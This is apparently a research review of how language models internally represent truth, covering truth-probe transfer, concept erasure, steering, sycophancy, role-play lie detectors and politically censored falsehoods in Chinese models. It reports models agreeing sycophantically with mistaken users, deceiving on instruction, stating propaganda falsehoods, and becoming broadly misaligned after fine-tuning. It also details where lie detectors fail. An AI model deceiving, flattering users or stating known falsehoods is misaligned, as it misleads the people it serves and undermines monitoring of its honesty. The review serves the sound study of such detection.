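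The number of directions is harder to interpret. A single difference between true and false statements can produce several directions, because the best probe usually tilts away from noisy dimensions instead of pointing straight from the false average to the true one. Suppose that true statements average (1, 1) and false ones average (−1, −1), with a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second. The best probe points along (4, 1). After INLP deletes this direction, only (−1, 4) remains, and the true and false averages still lie at 3/√17 ≈ 0.73 and −0.73 along it. A second probe would therefore score about 0.70, even though the two averages differ only along (1, 1).

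LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this. As *LEACE* (2023) describes, it makes the smallest change to the activations that removes their covariance with a label. For a true-or-false label, the formula can be written as

x′ = x − δ · [v·(x − μ)] / (v·δ), where v = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the true and false averages, and v is the best linear probe. LEACE measures how far x lies along v but subtracts along δ. In the example, μ = (0, 0), δ = (2, 2) and v points along (4, 1). For the true average, v·x = 5 and v·δ = 10, so LEACE subtracts half of δ and moves the average to (0, 0). It also moves the false average to (0, 0). When the two averages are equal, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under the usual training objectives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, after the data are rescaled to vary equally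 in every dimension, erasing a two-way label requires removing at most one direction.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to look for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. They erased one of the five kinds, retrained probes on each of the others and tested them on all five. If all five relied on a single shared direction, erasing it would ruin every probe, and if each had only its own direction, the erasure would affect only the erased kind. The retrained probes remained perfect on their own domain and fell to chance on the erased one, as LEACE is designed to ensure. On the remaining domains, they either still worked or failed completely, depending on which domain was erased and which one the probe was trained on.

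To explain this pattern, they fitted a model that divides the activations into parts shared by different sets of domains. The best fit gave most of the capacity to parts shared by three to six domains, rather than to parts shared by all domains or specific to one. They conclude that transfer sometimes fails because different groups of domains share different truth directions, not just because the training data lacked variety. This qualifies their main argument. A general direction that a single-domain probe missed may exist, but in this analysis it doesn't hold most of the information about truth.

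The specific directions might also be quirks of the datasets. If Gemini tended to word false fictional claims in a certain way, we would expect to find a direction that works on that dataset and nowhere else. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may contain such cues. They plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variance and found true and false statements mixed together, but this rules out only crude differences. Garg's test, which measures how well the wording alone predicts the labels, would be more informative. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) raises the same problem for hallucination detectors. Low cosines between directions from different datasets could mean that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, or only that they use different prompt templates, formats and labelling rules.

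### Does a pooled probe show that truth is shared?

The best evidence for a fully general direction comes from the probe trained on all ten datasets. It was tested on new examples, so it hadn't just memorised its training data. But that training data included labelled examples from every domain in the test, so the probe's direction could be the sum of ten unrelated ones.

Whether this would work depends on how well each domain separates true from false. Suppose ten domains have ten unrelated, perpendicular truth directions, with the true and false averages d standard deviations apart in each. A probe that adds up all ten directions picks up the signal from one and the noise from all of them, so

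AUROC = Φ(d / √20)

If d is 2.8, a probe for a single domain scores 0.98 but the sum scores only 0.73. If d is 10, the sum scores 0.99. The single-domain probes in these experiments had nearly perfect AUROC, which doesn't show whether the gap was large or enormous. The pooled probe's success is therefore compatible with ten unrelated directions. The five kinds of truth do share something, because probes trained on one of them worked on the others. For sycophantic lying, the main evidence of a shared direction is the pooled probe's success, which is weak evidence.

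The expectation-inverted set makes this weakness easier to see. One way to test whether pooled training can succeed without a shared representation of truth is to reverse the labels in one domain. The expectation-inverted set does roughly this, and the pooled probe still worked. A linear probe can't do this using truth and the type of request as two separate features, because the correct label depends on their combination. It needs another feature, such as whether the reply does what the user asked, or a direction that matters only when the model is pretending to be dishonest. Either way, the direction that works on all ten datasets can't simply be a truth direction.

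A stricter test would leave a whole domain out of training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Jayabahu reports a failure that is harder to explain by a lack of variety in the training data. Probes trained on both ally and rival conversations, which included both honest and deceptive ones, identified a secret bit perfectly when the prompt stated it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the same probes scored as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on that task reached 1.000.

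Azizian and colleagues also tested mixtures of tasks, and concluded that models have several irreconcilable geometries of truth. Their experiments differ from those of Ying and colleagues in several ways:

| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of the mixture | A task absent from the training | New examples from the domains in the training |
| Meaning of the label | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Whether a supplied statement is true, or whether the model's reply counts as a lie |
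| Material | Trivia, reading, biology and arithmetic problems | Short statements, multiple-choice questions and deception scenarios |
| Models | Three with up to 8 billion parameters | Mainly one with 70 billion |
| Layer | The last, or one three-quarters of the way through | A middle layer, chosen because probes transferred best there |

The first difference is probably the most important. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven of their tasks at once, and it performed only slightly worse than probes trained for each task. Ying and colleagues got a similar result with their pooled probe. The two groups mostly agree that a probe can cover many domains if it was trained on all of them, but often fails on one it wasn't trained on. They disagree about whether covering the domains it was trained on is enough to call a probe's direction general.

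A single linear probe can cover many kinds of truth. But a probe trained on pooled domains is weak evidence that the model itself uses one representation for all of them, since the researchers chose which domains to combine. The most relevant test is whether adding more kinds of training data improves accuracy on kinds that are still missing. Liu and colleagues found that it did, raising accuracy on unseen kinds of task from barely above chance to about 70%. That supports a partly shared direction which narrow training misses, though there could still be many domain-specific directions.

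A probe that fails to transfer may lack only a modest amount of information about the new domain. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, 500 labelled examples from a new dataset were enough to bring probes on Mistral-7B to an average AUROC above 0.70. This doesn't show whether the examples corrected a shared direction or supplied a new one.

### Steering with general and specific directions

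If the model uses a general truth direction, steering along it ought to affect what the model says. Ying and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. They correspond to raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and lowering it by about 7%. Steering mainly changed the model's confidence and didn't reliably flip its answers. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

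The effects were larger where the model was already confident. On the tenth of questions where it was most confident, specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. Steering did very little on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Even the helpful directions therefore seem to strengthen knowledge the model already uses rather than recover knowledge it fails to use.

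Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, and that the model acts on the specific ones alone. Their other, less dramatic explanation is that the test consisted entirely of factual recall, which favors directions from factual datasets, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. A general direction might do better in a test that included several kinds of truth.

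A good probe may also make a poor steering vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best probe points along (4, 1), but the change from a false statement to a true one is along (1, 1). Adding the probe's direction to a false statement's activation moves it mostly sideways, to a region where both kinds of statement are uncommon. Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals. At one layer, steering with the probe that read the secret bit more accurately changed the answers less. When the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with that probe and from 16% to 93% with the less accurate one. Even the larger effect may only be a push towards the answer "1" rather than towards truthfulness.

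Marks and Tegmark used a direction found from statements about cities to change a model's judgements of Spanish translations. This is better evidence that models use something shared across domains. But they steered how a model judged statements it was given, while Ying and colleagues steered a model's choice of answer. A model could use one truth direction whenever it judges a claim and still produce its answers another way.

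### What post-training changes

Post-training seems to widen an existing gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, using probes trained on every kind of truth except ethical. These probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat versions. Even the base models' scores are too low for reliable detection, so the gap seems to exist before post-training.

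The pattern is less robust than the Llama results suggest, because in two Qwen models it appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily. The penalty is a setting of the probe, not the model, so at least part of the difference in results depends on how the researchers look for a shared direction.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) challenges the idea that sycophancy and other falsehoods have separate mechanisms. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study measured how much each head's output changed when a user's opinion was wrong instead of right, and when a plain statement was false instead of true. The two lists of most responsive heads overlapped by 40 to 87%. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from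 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging plain statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the model often detects the user's mistake, and that these heads help keep it from agreeing.

Pandey's probes also transferred better. Probes trained on sycophancy scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on false statements in three models, though only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the contrast with Ying and colleagues to full probes picking up features peculiar to each task, while differences of averages keep mainly what the tasks share. However, Pandey's scores also came from full probes (logistic regressions on complete activations), so this can't be the whole explanation. Where the researchers read the activations may matter more. Pandey read them at the end of the prompt, when the model has seen the user's claim but hasn't answered, while Ying and colleagues averaged them over the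 answer. A model could represent a user's mistake in much the same way as any other falsehood, but represent its own agreement with that mistake differently.

Shared heads also don't imply a shared truth direction. When Pandey tested agreement with opinions on questions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were involved, but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness. The heads may play a more general role in evaluating what a user says.

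Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training separates the two directions, and that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Pandey's results make this doubtful. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which share a base model but had different post-training, the sycophancy rate fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap in heads only fell from 79% to 71%. Pandey also trained two smaller models to disagree with mistaken users. In one of them, Mistral-7B, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but the AUROC for transfer from sycophancy to false statements only fell from 0.844 to 0.836. Llama-3.3-70B is also the main model in which Ying and colleagues found that truth probes barely work on sycophantic lying. That model is rarely sycophantic, so a wide separation between the two directions evidently doesn't make a model sycophantic.

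## How do models represent truth in fiction and role-play?

"Frodo carried the One Ring" is true in Tolkien's novel, although neither Frodo nor the ring ever existed. Most sentences are either true both in the real world and in the context of the surrounding text, or false in both, so a probe trained on them can do well by tracking either kind of truth. In fiction and role-play the two can differ, and when they do, the probe's output can match only one of them.

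Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth work well on fictional statements, which were labeled true or false according to the story. A probe for literal truth should have scored "Peter Pan can fly" and "Peter Pan cannot fly" alike, or even scored the second higher, since someone who doesn't exist can't fly. For well-known stories, then, the truth direction seems to follow the story, even when the prompt asks for a fact.

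### Familiar stories and invented names

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined where statements from fiction fall among a model's activations. They tested 16 open models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Besides true and false statements, they included two kinds that are neither. Some came from familiar fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used names that a program had invented, such as the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates.

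They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one group as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of its verdicts on held-out true statements changed:

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Familiar fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

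The activations stayed the same throughout, so these changes come entirely from the probe's boundary. How far the boundary has to move depends on where the relabelled group lies. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for statements with invented names and 2.28 for fiction. Fiction was also further away than random vectors with the same overall spread (1.37). A probe can include a distant cluster by tilting its boundary slightly, but labelling the statements with invented names true forces the boundary through a crowded region. The small shifts for fiction therefore show that models represent it separately from fact, but not whether they represent it as true or false.

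Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since Bikini Bottom appears many times in models' training data, always in stories, and Norminsk never appears. Wording is a less likely explanation for cities, because the fictional statements about them had letter patterns much like the factual ones but very different activations.

The 40.6% for definitions probably exaggerates how fragile that subject is. The dataset has about 3,500 statements with invented words but only about 2,500 true definitions, so after relabelling, most of the probe's "true" examples contained invented words. Medicine allows a fairer comparison, with 1,000 statements with invented names and 804 fictional ones. The invented names still changed about nine times as many verdicts there. The ranking of subjects also depends on the measure. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*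 (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested how often a probe still rates a believed statement as true when the prompt first supposes another statement the model doesn't reject. Medicine scored lowest at 0.71, compared with 0.74 for definitions and 0.88 for cities.

Invented names affect models' answers as well as probes. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the relabelled statements in the prompt and asked the models whether a true statement was true, false or neither. In the worst case, the models stopped answering "true" for 36.3% of the statements they had called true without this context.

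Probes trained on fact can work on fiction, even though the two lie far apart, because the same direction can separate true from false in both. Suppose that true facts are at (1, 0), false facts at (−1, 0), story truths at (1, 5) and story falsehoods at (−1, 5). The first coordinate then separates true from false in both pairs. Consistent with this, relabelling only the statements that are true in their stories changed few factual verdicts (1.0%, 1.3% and 5.8%). This is weak support, because a probe that handled fiction separately could also leave those verdicts unchanged.

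### A third class beside true and false

A probe with only two verdicts has to put Norminsk somewhere. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes a third. If K is everything a model has learned, a statement φ is

- true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities fall short of their thresholds ζ and ξ.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three classes (true, false and neither) and combined the scores into probabilities. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, "neither" had its own detectable signal. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even when they could abstain. A confident classification from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the statement as either true or false.

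However, all of the "neither" statements used invented names, so the third detector may only recognise names the model has never seen. The detector also doesn't settle how the model treats claims about Frodo. By the definition above, Frodo carrying the ring could easily count as true for the model, because its training text strongly supports the claim. Claims about Frodo and Norminsk are both neither true nor false of the world, but in the activations that Dies and colleagues measured, familiar fiction was far from both invented names and facts.

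### Lines spoken in character

In role-play, the questions can be about ordinary subjects such as astronomy or medicine, with only the prompt setting up the fiction. To test lie detectors in this setting, von Klinski and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answer 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 characters. The characters included flat-earthers, astrologers, historical figures such as a phlogiston chemist, and inhabitants of fictional worlds such as Harry Potter's. The models answered every question correctly as the default assistant, so ignorance can't explain the false answers they gave in character.

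Most existing detectors seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But all the false answers followed a character's prompt and all the true ones followed the assistant's, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt and scored them again. These are some of the results for Llama:

| What the detector was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
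|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Some detectors may have failed because they responded to obedience rather than honesty. In the test in the last column, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the detector compares a correct sum in round brackets with an incorrect one in square brackets. Eight of the nine detectors based on earlier work scored below 0.5, so they tended to favour the obedient wrong answer. Assistants are trained to be honest, so honesty and obedience usually coincide in the examples that detectors learn from. They conflict in role-play, where a model playing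 a flat-earther disobeys the prompt if it says the Earth is round.

The new mixture breaks this link. It consists of simple true and false statements, their negations, and questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" is labeled honest. A version without chemical symbols, limited to cities and Spanish translations, did equally well.

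The probe's results are good evidence for a general truth direction. No character appeared in the training data, yet the probe identified the answer the default assistant would give while the model was speaking as a phrenologist or a medieval physician. It also worked on the Gemma models, scoring 0.900 and 0.988 when both answers came after the character's prompt.

But the direction is clearer in some frames than in others. In all three models, the new probe did worst on a character from fiction, and on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for the British wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about these consistent worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. That fits the Peter Pan result. One question for the wizard is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and a probe that tracks what is true in the story would get it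 wrong.

Obedience can't fully explain the older detectors' failures either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector scored 0.990 on the obedience test and passed two similar tests, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt. The conversations were also only one turn long, and Lampinen and colleagues found in 2026 that truth representations can change substantially over a conversation.

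### Does playing a character change what the model treats as true?

A high AUROC shows that the model's activations rank the true answer above the character's false one. But role-play might raise the scores of both, so the false answer may no longer score as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) therefore puts probe scores on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. It mainly studies Llama 3.3 70B, using 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Herodotus and a generic Victorian spiritualist.

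The experiment used two sets of falsehoods for each character. One contained things the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous ether carries light. The other contained falsehoods the character would have rejected, on matched topics. If role-play changes what the model represents as true, the scores for the character's own false beliefs should rise towards 1, and the scores for the other falsehoods shouldn't.

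Prompts and light fine-tuning changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores. After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The false beliefs must have scored about 0.38 before training, so a score of 0.43 doesn't necessarily mean that the model came to treat them as neither true nor false. Old scientific errors tend to sound plausible, which may be enough to put their scores near the middle.

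The model does represent what the character would think. A second probe distinguished the character's false beliefs from the matched falsehoods with 95% accuracy, and its direction had a cosine of almost 0 with the truth direction. A low cosine can be misleading, as the comparison of probes across domains showed, but the truth probe also gave both sets of falsehoods similarly low scores. The model therefore seems to represent the character's beliefs without representing them as true.

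The model's behaviour under questioning supports the same conclusion. Sturgeon and colleagues inserted a claim as the model's own answer, then replied that many experts disagree. The lightly trained models stood by the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for truths the character would have accepted. They often retracted the claim while staying in character. A general tendency to please the user wouldn't produce such a large difference between true and false claims, though willingness to back down isn't a pure measure of belief.

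More intensive training did change the representation. One method gives the model a written description of the character's outlook, trains it to prefer replies that fit, and then trains it on self-descriptions in character. This raised the character's false beliefs by 0.20 more than the matched falsehoods, whereas light fine-tuning produced no gap (−0.03). The models also defended those beliefs 62% of the time and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before the training. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the changes in the representation were at most about half as large.

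The biggest shift came from training that involved no character. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice became broadly misaligned, and statements such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, which is still well short of the full distance from false to true.

One weakness of these measurements is that the model read the statements in a user's message instead of writing them. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn, but the model still hadn't chosen the words. Von Klinski and colleagues scored answers that the model wrote itself, so the two sets of experiments partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Both suggest that a model prompted to play a character mostly represents the character's false lines as false, while a model trained deeply enough to play the character comes somewhat closer to representing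 them as true.

### When is a false line a lie?

Since models mostly represent their lines in prompted role-play as false, a definition of lying based only on the model's representations would count most of those lines as lies. But a user who asked the model to play a Ptolemaic astronomer isn't deceived, while a user who doesn't know that a company's prompt set up the character may be. A truth probe gives the same reading in both cases because it doesn't measure what the user knows about the role-play. After intensive character training, a false line may be closer to a sincere mistake, which even a perfectly working probe could miss.

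A role-play frame can also act as a domain boundary, much as the word "not" does. Outside role-play, the true answer is usually also the obedient and expected one, so a probe can learn a mixture of these features. In role-play, the true answer and the obedient one differ, and the probe's performance depends on which feature makes up more of the mixture. The "Did you lie?" detector's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on the same questions and answers when only the prompt before the true answers changed. A model's truthfulness about astronomy can therefore look general or specific depending on whether the tests include role-playing an astronomer who believes in epicycles.

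## Can a model be truthful on most subjects and false on a few political ones?

Some models answer accurately about science and most of history but state falsehoods about a few political topics, even when nobody has asked them to lie or play a character. The clearest examples are open models from Chinese developers. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, they often give false answers but sometimes give correct ones. The models can often recognise their own false answers as false, and training them to be honest about unrelated matters makes their answers on these topics more truthful.

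### How narrow the falsehoods are

A model can be false on some political subjects and still know a great deal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 89.3% on a broad test of academic knowledge, close to the 89.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5. But when asked political questions in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English.

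A talking point isn't always false, so accuracy has to be tested separately. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22%, while the rates for the five models from outside China ranged from 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. But two of the four Chinese models had rates of only about 8%. One of them, BaiChuan, refused 60% of the questions, which probably left it fewer chances to be wrong. The gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much smaller on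 30 less sensitive topics.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, came closer to changing only the topic by pairing questions about sensitive Chinese events with similar questions about Western ones, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda that denies established facts). All nine models scored about 1 on the Western events. On the Chinese events, seven of the eight Chinese models averaged between 3.5 and 5 when asked in Chinese. The match isn't perfect, because the Chinese-language questions were all accusatory or provocative, while the Western ones included neutral wording and were apparently in English.

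The language of the question also matters. One of these models, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused some and slanted many of its other answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected or gave only qualified help in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

A model that gives the right answer in English can't have missed the fact altogether, so regulation is a more likely cause of its false answers than ignorance. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't establish that regulation is the cause, and censored training text may also contribute.

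### What two Qwen models know

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of these falsehoods. The researchers used two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, including Tibet, Xinjiang and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them.

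The researchers also needed a list of true answers. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, answered each question 20 times. Other models split its answers into individual facts and checked them, and the researchers kept only facts that appeared at least three times. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about symbols people use to remember Tiananmen, the reference facts include candles and the image of Tank Man.

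Each Qwen model then answered every test question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash identified refusals, scored each remaining answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each reference fact. Casademunt and colleagues call the result an honesty score, although a model that did not know the facts would also score badly.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B after honesty training | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B after honesty training | GPT-4.1 mini |
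|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average honesty score | 43 | 52 | 17 | 40 | 94 |
| Reference facts stated per answer | 45% | 55% | 14% | 52% | 82% |
| Answers contradicting at least one fact | 37% | 33% | 45% | 37% | 4% |
| Refusals | 6% | 4% | 18% | 1% | 0% |

The untrained models' scores don't show how often they state falsehoods about politics in general, because the researchers chose questions that had already drawn false answers. The selection also favoured questions that drew false answers over ones that drew refusals, since a refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false answer scored close to 0. GPT-4.1 mini's score is high partly because the reference facts came from its own answers.

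The repeated answers give some indication of which facts the models have learned. Over ten answers, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the reference facts correctly more often than it contradicted them, and the reverse was true for 22%. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 44%. A model is unlikely to produce a detail like Tank Man by guessing, but some reference facts are much easier to infer from the question. For example, one question is about an incident in the Hong Kong metro on 31 August 2019, and one of its reference facts is that large protests were taking place that year.

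An occasional correct answer also doesn't show which answer the model represents as true. Its training text presumably contained both the official account and others, and it may have learned to reproduce them without marking any of them as true. Ren and colleagues assume that a model believes whatever it answers consistently when not under pressure. By that standard, a Qwen model that always gives the official account believes it, and one that alternates between accounts has no settled belief. The assumption works when pressure in the prompt causes the lie, but not when training has changed the model's answer to a question asked without pressure.

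### Honesty training on unrelated matters

To test whether honesty carries over to the censored topics, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned both models on unrelated conversations. In each one, the assistant gives an honest or deceptive answer, and the user asks whether it was fully honest and unbiased. The models learned to answer that question truthfully. Qwen3-32B wrote the training answers, so the models couldn't have picked up facts about Tiananmen from a Western model.

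The smaller model improved the most. The share of reference facts it stated in a typical answer rose from 14% to 52%, and the share it stated correctly more often than not over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. Since the training contained none of these facts, the model must already have had them. This improvement is much better evidence of suppressed knowledge than the occasional correct answer.

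Falsehoods declined less than omissions and refusals. The share of the larger model's answers that contradicted a reference fact fell only from 37% to 33%, which is within the margin of error. This measure may understate the improvement, because an answer that covers more facts has more chances to get one wrong. On the pooled measure, the larger model mostly contradicted 17% of the facts, down from 22%, and the smaller model mostly contradicted 20%, down from 44%.

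It's less clear that learning honesty caused the improvement. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples, also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that extra training may undo some of the censorship, or that Alpaca's Western-written answers carry different political values. When they replaced those answers with ones from DeepSeek, the benefit disappeared, so extra training alone doesn't seem to be enough. Western answers can't explain the effect of the honesty data either, because a Qwen model wrote it. Some effect of practising honesty may therefore carry over to political subjects, but the researchers picked this dataset from several because it did best on ten similar questions.

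Other methods changed the prompt, the format of the conversation or the activations. Some worked better than honesty training on the larger model, but none removed all the falsehoods. The lowest rate of contradiction in Qwen3-32B was 17%. The methods that needed no access to the weights also worked on three much larger Chinese models. In DeepSeek-R1, the best of them cut the share of answers with a contradiction from 38% to 6%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 4%.

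These methods may succeed by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. For example, filling the conversation with random chat also raised the honesty score. One of the most effective methods has the model continue a transcript in the voice of an unbiased AI. Its success shows that the model can produce the facts, but not that it represents them as true, since models can also produce what a phrenologist would say.

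### Recognising false answers

A model could know the facts and still fail to notice when its own answer contradicts them. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by having each Qwen model judge answers it had given earlier. They counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 50, stated more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated at most half of the facts. They left out answers on which these measures disagreed, which probably made the task easier.

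| Method | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-32B: true answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: true answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 90% | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| The Qwen model judges it as if another model had written it | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| The Qwen model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate or biased | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
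| A linear probe | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |

Qwen3-32B was right 86% of the time when it judged its own answers presented as another model's, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini, counting errors on true and false answers equally. The smaller model was right 83% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini, so "nearly as good" fits the larger model better. This is good evidence that the censorship doesn't affect every use of the knowledge. A model that states a falsehood when asked about Xinjiang can often identify it as false when asked to check it. But when the smaller model had to say whether its own last answer was inaccurate, it did worse than chance.

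The probe's success is harder to interpret. It was trained on 306 pairs of identical assistant statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In each pair, one copy follows an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate, so the labels record the instruction rather than whether the statement is true. Similar detectors failed on role-play when the true and false answers followed the same prompt. Here the true and false answers also came from the same questions, with no instruction to lie, so it's encouraging that the probe worked at all.

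Casademunt and colleagues take this transfer as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But the same probes had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.53 on TruthfulQA, so they were poor at telling true answers from common misconceptions. They may be responding partly to something else, such as the tone of an official statement. In the larger model, the researchers also set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, but it flagged 43% of truthful answers on the censored topics.

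All of these results depend on model judges, as do the political-censorship labels in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each answer as truthful, deceptive or a refusal. Frank compared three model judges with a human rater and found that the models flagged political evasion two to three times as often as the human did. Judging whether an answer contradicts a specific fact is probably easier than judging whether it is evasive, but an answer that vaguely repeats the official account could still count as either a contradiction or an omission.

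If censorship is a separate layer on top of intact knowledge, removing it should leave accurate answers. Frank tested this by deleting the direction in the activations that separates politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones. Across three models from different developers, the share of accurate answers rose only from 47% to 53% (15 to 17 of 32 answers). In Qwen3-8B, 39% of the answers after the deletion named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that the signal for sensitivity is entangled with factual knowledge in that model. But some of the deletions were strong enough to make its answers incoherent, so the errors may partly reflect general damage.

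### Partisan questions in other countries

Chatbots can make political errors without censorship or partisanship. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting basic voting facts wrong before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Other governments' restrictions may also affect what models discuss. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, though refusing a question isn't the same as answering it falsely.

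The best evidence on partisan accuracy comes from persuasion experiments. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had models use facts to argue for a candidate in conversations with voters. Another model with web access then rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100. Claims for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower than claims for Kamala Harris. In the standard version of the Canadian and Polish experiments, claims for the right-leaning candidate also scored lower, but only by about 3 points in Canada and 6 in Poland. Accuracy did not differ significantly between arguments for and against legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

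The gap between Harris and Trump appeared in models from more than one developer. Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and claims for Trump scored 49 points lower on average than claims for Harris. This gap was larger than in the original conversations partly because it covered only opening replies, and the claims for Trump in those conversations became more accurate in later turns. Two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, were the most accurate of the 12, with average scores of 62 and 59, compared with 54 for GPT-4o. Models from developers known for falsehoods about Chinese politics can therefore be relatively accurate about American politics.

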